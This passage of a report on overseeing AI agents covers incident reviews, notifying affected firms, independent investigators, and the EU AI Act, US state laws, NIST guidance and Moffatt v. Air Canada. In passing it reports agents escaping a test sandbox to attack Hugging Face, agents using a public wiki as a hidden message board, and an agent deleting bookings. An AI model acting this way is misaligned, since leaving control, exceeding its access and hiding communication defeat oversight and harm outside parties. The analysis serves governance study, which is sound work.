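Delayed work is often the biggest drawback of acting on a log. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days in September, according to The Tribune. Anthropic paused higher-risk training for several weeks after the July incidents. In April it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. An engineer who pauses a run can see the delay immediately but may never learn what the pause prevented, and colleagues with a deadline will see only the delay. Written rules help because the engineer can point to them, but managers also have to accept some pauses that turn out to have been unnecessary.

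### Reviewing the incident and telling those affected

Once the agent has stopped, the company needs an honest account from the people involved. In engineering, a blameless review looks for the conditions that led to a mistake and does not punish the person who made it. Anthropic invoked this tradition in July when it said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, even though an outside firm had shared in the misunderstanding.

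Staff who expect punishment will report fewer problems, so their employer will learn of fewer while the problems are still small. Reviewers at the booking company should ask why an old key still worked and why it was stored where an agent could find it. If the company only reprimands the engineer who left it there, the next engineer who makes the same mistake may delete the key and say nothing. Leniency should cover an honest mistake that someone reports, but not a manager who hides an alert to protect a launch date.

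Reviews should also cover near misses, failures that could have caused harm but did not. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that aviation and healthcare collect extensive data on near misses as well as accidents. The sighting of OpenAI's message board in May would have qualified. The board had hurt nobody at that point, and reviewers could have asked what else agents might do with a shared service that reached the internet.

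A company may need to notify affected outside organisations before it finishes its review, because they may not have noticed anything themselves, as in Anthropic's case. They mainly need to know when the agent acted, which accounts and credentials it used, and which addresses it connected from, so that they can search their own logs and change their passwords. The first notice need not explain why the agent acted as it did. A deployer can prepare by deciding in advance who sends these notices and by keeping contact details for the companies whose systems its agents use.

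The victim of an incident caused by an AI agent sometimes can't tell whose agent it was, as Hugging Face could not at first. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it. It also recommends that developers report near misses, preserve specified data and make plans to fix failures, which someone would then check. To encourage early and candid reports, it proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that come forward.

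### Who should investigate

A company that investigates itself decides which records outsiders see. Casar complained in September that Anthropic had refused to release the logs he asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions. METR's investigation at OpenAI, which depended on the company's consent, did not cover why staff who saw warnings in May and June let the work continue, which is the most important question for a study of careless deployment.

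METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder, it asks that they be allowed to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. This would give researchers much more access than METR had at OpenAI, but a company could still refuse. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with a narrower one to establish the basic facts.

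Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body to investigate AI incidents, with companies required to cooperate. Their model is the NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash. The NTSB can compel evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. Under their proposal, reported in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, investigations would begin only after defined triggers, be limited to the incident and protect some confidential information.

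Senator Ed Markey has introduced a bill to create a similar board. ExecutiveGov reports that it would have five members, the power to subpoena evidence and a duty to publish its findings. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The bill would also create a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, which would partly address the worry that companies will record less if investigators can later demand their records.

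An investigator with legal powers could settle disputes that voluntary reports leave open, such as what OpenAI's staff knew in May. It would need people who understand AI agents, and most of them work for the companies it would investigate or depend on those companies for access. It would also take on few cases. Markey's board would investigate major incidents, particularly those affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure, so a firm like PocketOS would still have to work out for itself what its agent had done.

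## What the law requires of deployers and developers

Most practices that limit careless deployment are voluntary, including OpenAI's new response rules. The European Union has made several of these practices legal duties, but mainly for uses of AI very different from those in the Replit and PocketOS incidents. In the United States, a few states regulate the largest AI developers. If an ordinary company gives a coding agent too much access, its customers are more likely than an AI regulator to hold it accountable.

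### Which AI systems count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive purposes, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. A system with an Annex III purpose can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical step.

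"AI agent" is not a legal category. The European Commission explains that an agent will typically count as an AI system under the Act. Whether it is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, not on what it can access. The booking company's agent is not high-risk, even though it could delete 20,000 customer bookings, while a program that ranks the company's job applicants normally is, even if it can only read their files. If a manager starts using a general office agent to rank applicants, the company may also take on a provider's duties, because it has given the agent a high-risk purpose.

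There is a case for drawing the line this way, because the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, and a company that loses its own database already has a strong reason to be more careful. But outsiders often share the loss, as the car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS did.

Data protection law covers some of what the AI Act does not. EU privacy law continues to apply alongside the Act, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The accidental loss of personal data can be a breach under privacy law, and a company must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A booking company in the EU might therefore have to report the deletion, although the AI Act would not have required it to keep the agent's log.

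The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not in force yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

### Records, overseers and a stop button

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working.

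The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar method.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias but requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not help much, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice from an AI.

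For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. If each checker independently misses 30% of false matches, only 9% get past both, but more will if the second checker trusts the first.

Deployers have duties of their own, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. They must:

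- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions;
- suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk of the kind the Act defines;
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

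Six months is a sensible minimum, and would have been long enough to preserve the evidence of Anthropic's earliest break-in. But the requirement covers only logs "under their control", and a deployer that uses a vendor's cloud service may hold only some of the records.

Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. The duty to assign people with proper support is therefore open to interpretation, and it sets no maximum number of systems per overseer or minimum time per decision.

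### Reporting incidents at the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the extra duties of these models' providers, which include testing and securing the models, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 55, providers must send these reports to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and it made its first formal requests for information on August 29.

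A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines for reporting incidents. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines only work if companies notice what their agents have done. In the Hugging Face case, a five-day deadline counted from the break-in would have passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

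It is also unclear how serious an incident has to be. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A stolen password or a defaced website might not qualify.

ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI sent the Commission a report after its agents used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board. Outside researchers had counted 14,666 edits there by 3,103 agents between May 11 and July 2. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The lack of a formal report does not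 establish a violation, because the incident may have fallen below the reporting threshold.

### Models that never reach the market

OpenAI says the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Article 55's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which OpenAI had not done with this one.

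*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives arguments for and against the view that the Act covers internal models, and treats the question as open. The strongest argument for coverage has three steps. First, a model is of little practical use until the developer connects it to tools, which turns it into an AI system. Second, under the Act, a system is "put into service" when a provider supplies it for its own use in the EU. Third, according to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a provider's model counts as placed on the market once the provider has built it into a system that is in service. An internal coding agent at a European office would fit this description well.

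The argument against starts from the Act's exclusions, which cover research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service, and systems built and used solely for scientific research. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes, if the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But its next sentence, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide judges but do not create duties themselves.

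Pistillo's reading seems persuasive for everyday internal work but weaker for hacking tests, which look like the "testing" that the Act excludes. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to leave the sandbox.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks, and notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* adds that a Commission official thinks it can apply when a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. So far the Commission has only asked for information.

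*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One possible basis for reporting it is that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, took part alongside unreleased models. If only unreleased models had attacked Hugging Face, the duty to report could have been much less certain, even if the damage had been the same.

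### State laws and federal guidance in the US

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), whistleblower protections begin on January 1, 2027, and the requirements for audits and published safety frameworks begin a year later. Wilson Sonsini reports that most duties apply to "large frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. PocketOS and Replit's customers are far below that threshold, so most of the law's duties don't apply to them.

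SB 315 deals with internal models more directly than the EU's Act does. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), each developer must publish a framework that covers its cybersecurity, its governance and the risks of using its models internally. An auditor then checks whether the developer complies. Such an audit could have found that OpenAI's staff left a test running after a warning. Whether that counted as a failure would depend partly on what OpenAI had promised to do.

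New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Pozza, Scott and White note that developers must disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and people who suffer harm cannot sue under it. The Act does not regulate deployers as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

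These laws concern catastrophes. California's law, on which Illinois largely modelled its own, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It requires developers to report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not have to be reported, unless the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

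Federal guidance covers more companies, but a private company can ignore it unless a customer, an insurer or a contract requires compliance. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, advises organisations to monitor systems after deployment, plan their response to incidents and make someone responsible for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue already covers least privilege and the protection of logs, two of the measures most relevant to PocketOS.

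State officials can also use their ordinary investigative powers. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

A deployer can be held responsible under general law even where no AI law applies. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

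In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

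That last point matters most for oversight because it made the deployer responsible for checking. The award was about C$650 plus interest and fees, and the decision does not bind other courts. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the conversation, which many customers would not have.

Liability of this kind can be a weak incentive. Suppose a chatbot costs 1,000 customers C$650 each and one in 100 of them brings a successful claim. The company would pay C$6,500 for C$650,000 of harm, and checking the chatbot's answers may cost it more than C$6,500.

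### Which steps of the oversight chain the laws cover

| Rule | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Recording, competent overseers, authority and a means of stopping | Who reads the logs, how often, and how fast someone must act |
| AI Act, Article 55 | General duties to reduce risk, and a report afterwards | All six steps in detail, and possibly internal models |
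| Illinois SB 315 | Whatever steps the developer's own framework includes | Minimum standards for each step, and ordinary deployers |
| New York RAISE Act | A report to the state afterwards | How the developer notices and stops an incident, and ordinary deployers |
| NIST guidance | Monitoring, assigned responsibility and shutdown | Any general obligation to follow it |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Compensation afterwards | All six steps, except through the threat of a claim |

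The high-risk rules come closest to covering the whole chain. They would have addressed the main weakness at Knight Capital, where nobody had the job of reading the warning emails. They are much weaker on the third and sixth steps. Deployers must "monitor" the system, but Article 26 does not require anyone to open the logs at set intervals. A stop button would have been too slow to help PocketOS, and Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not mention narrowing a system's access.

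### Does requiring a human overseer make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee algorithms, for example by requiring "meaningful" human input into a decision. He concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and argued that requiring it can do harm.

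His second claim depends on the first. A policy that allows a risky system only if someone oversees it gives the public a reason to accept the system. If the overseer can't catch the system's errors, the requirement protects nobody, yet the agency keeps using the system and can blame the overseer when it fails. Without the requirement, the agency might have had to show that the system was good enough to use. An expert in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

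Green's first claim is too strong if it covers every kind of checking. In the experiments, people caught many more harmful requests when they could see the consequences. An overseer who stops a third of serious errors is also better than none, as long as nobody relaxes other safeguards because the overseer is there. Green's warning applies most where the overseer is the main reason for allowing the system. It applies less to the AI Act, which also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy and risk management.

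One reply is to keep the human oversight requirement but demand proof that oversight works, which Green himself supports. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* suggests that a deployer should be able to name the reviewer, what triggers an intervention, what the reviewer may decide and where a problem goes next. The deployer should also have a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This evidence is better than an organisational chart, but a company could produce all of it and still have a reviewer who approves everything. A regulator could ask what share of planted errors reviewers caught, though Articles 14 and 26 do not require this figure.

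Green also proposes moving the main responsibility from individuals to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The decision would rest with people who have time to think and the power to refuse, instead of an employee with a queue of approvals.

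The proposal fits a welfare agency better than a software company that wants to try a new coding agent. Public approval for every such choice would be slow, and most of the choices are harmless. Illinois's audits apply a similar idea to private companies, but developers will choose and pay their own auditors, who will check them after the models are built. For an ordinary deployer, the nearest equivalent is a manager outside the project who can refuse the agent access to live data until the team has shown that it can stop the agent.
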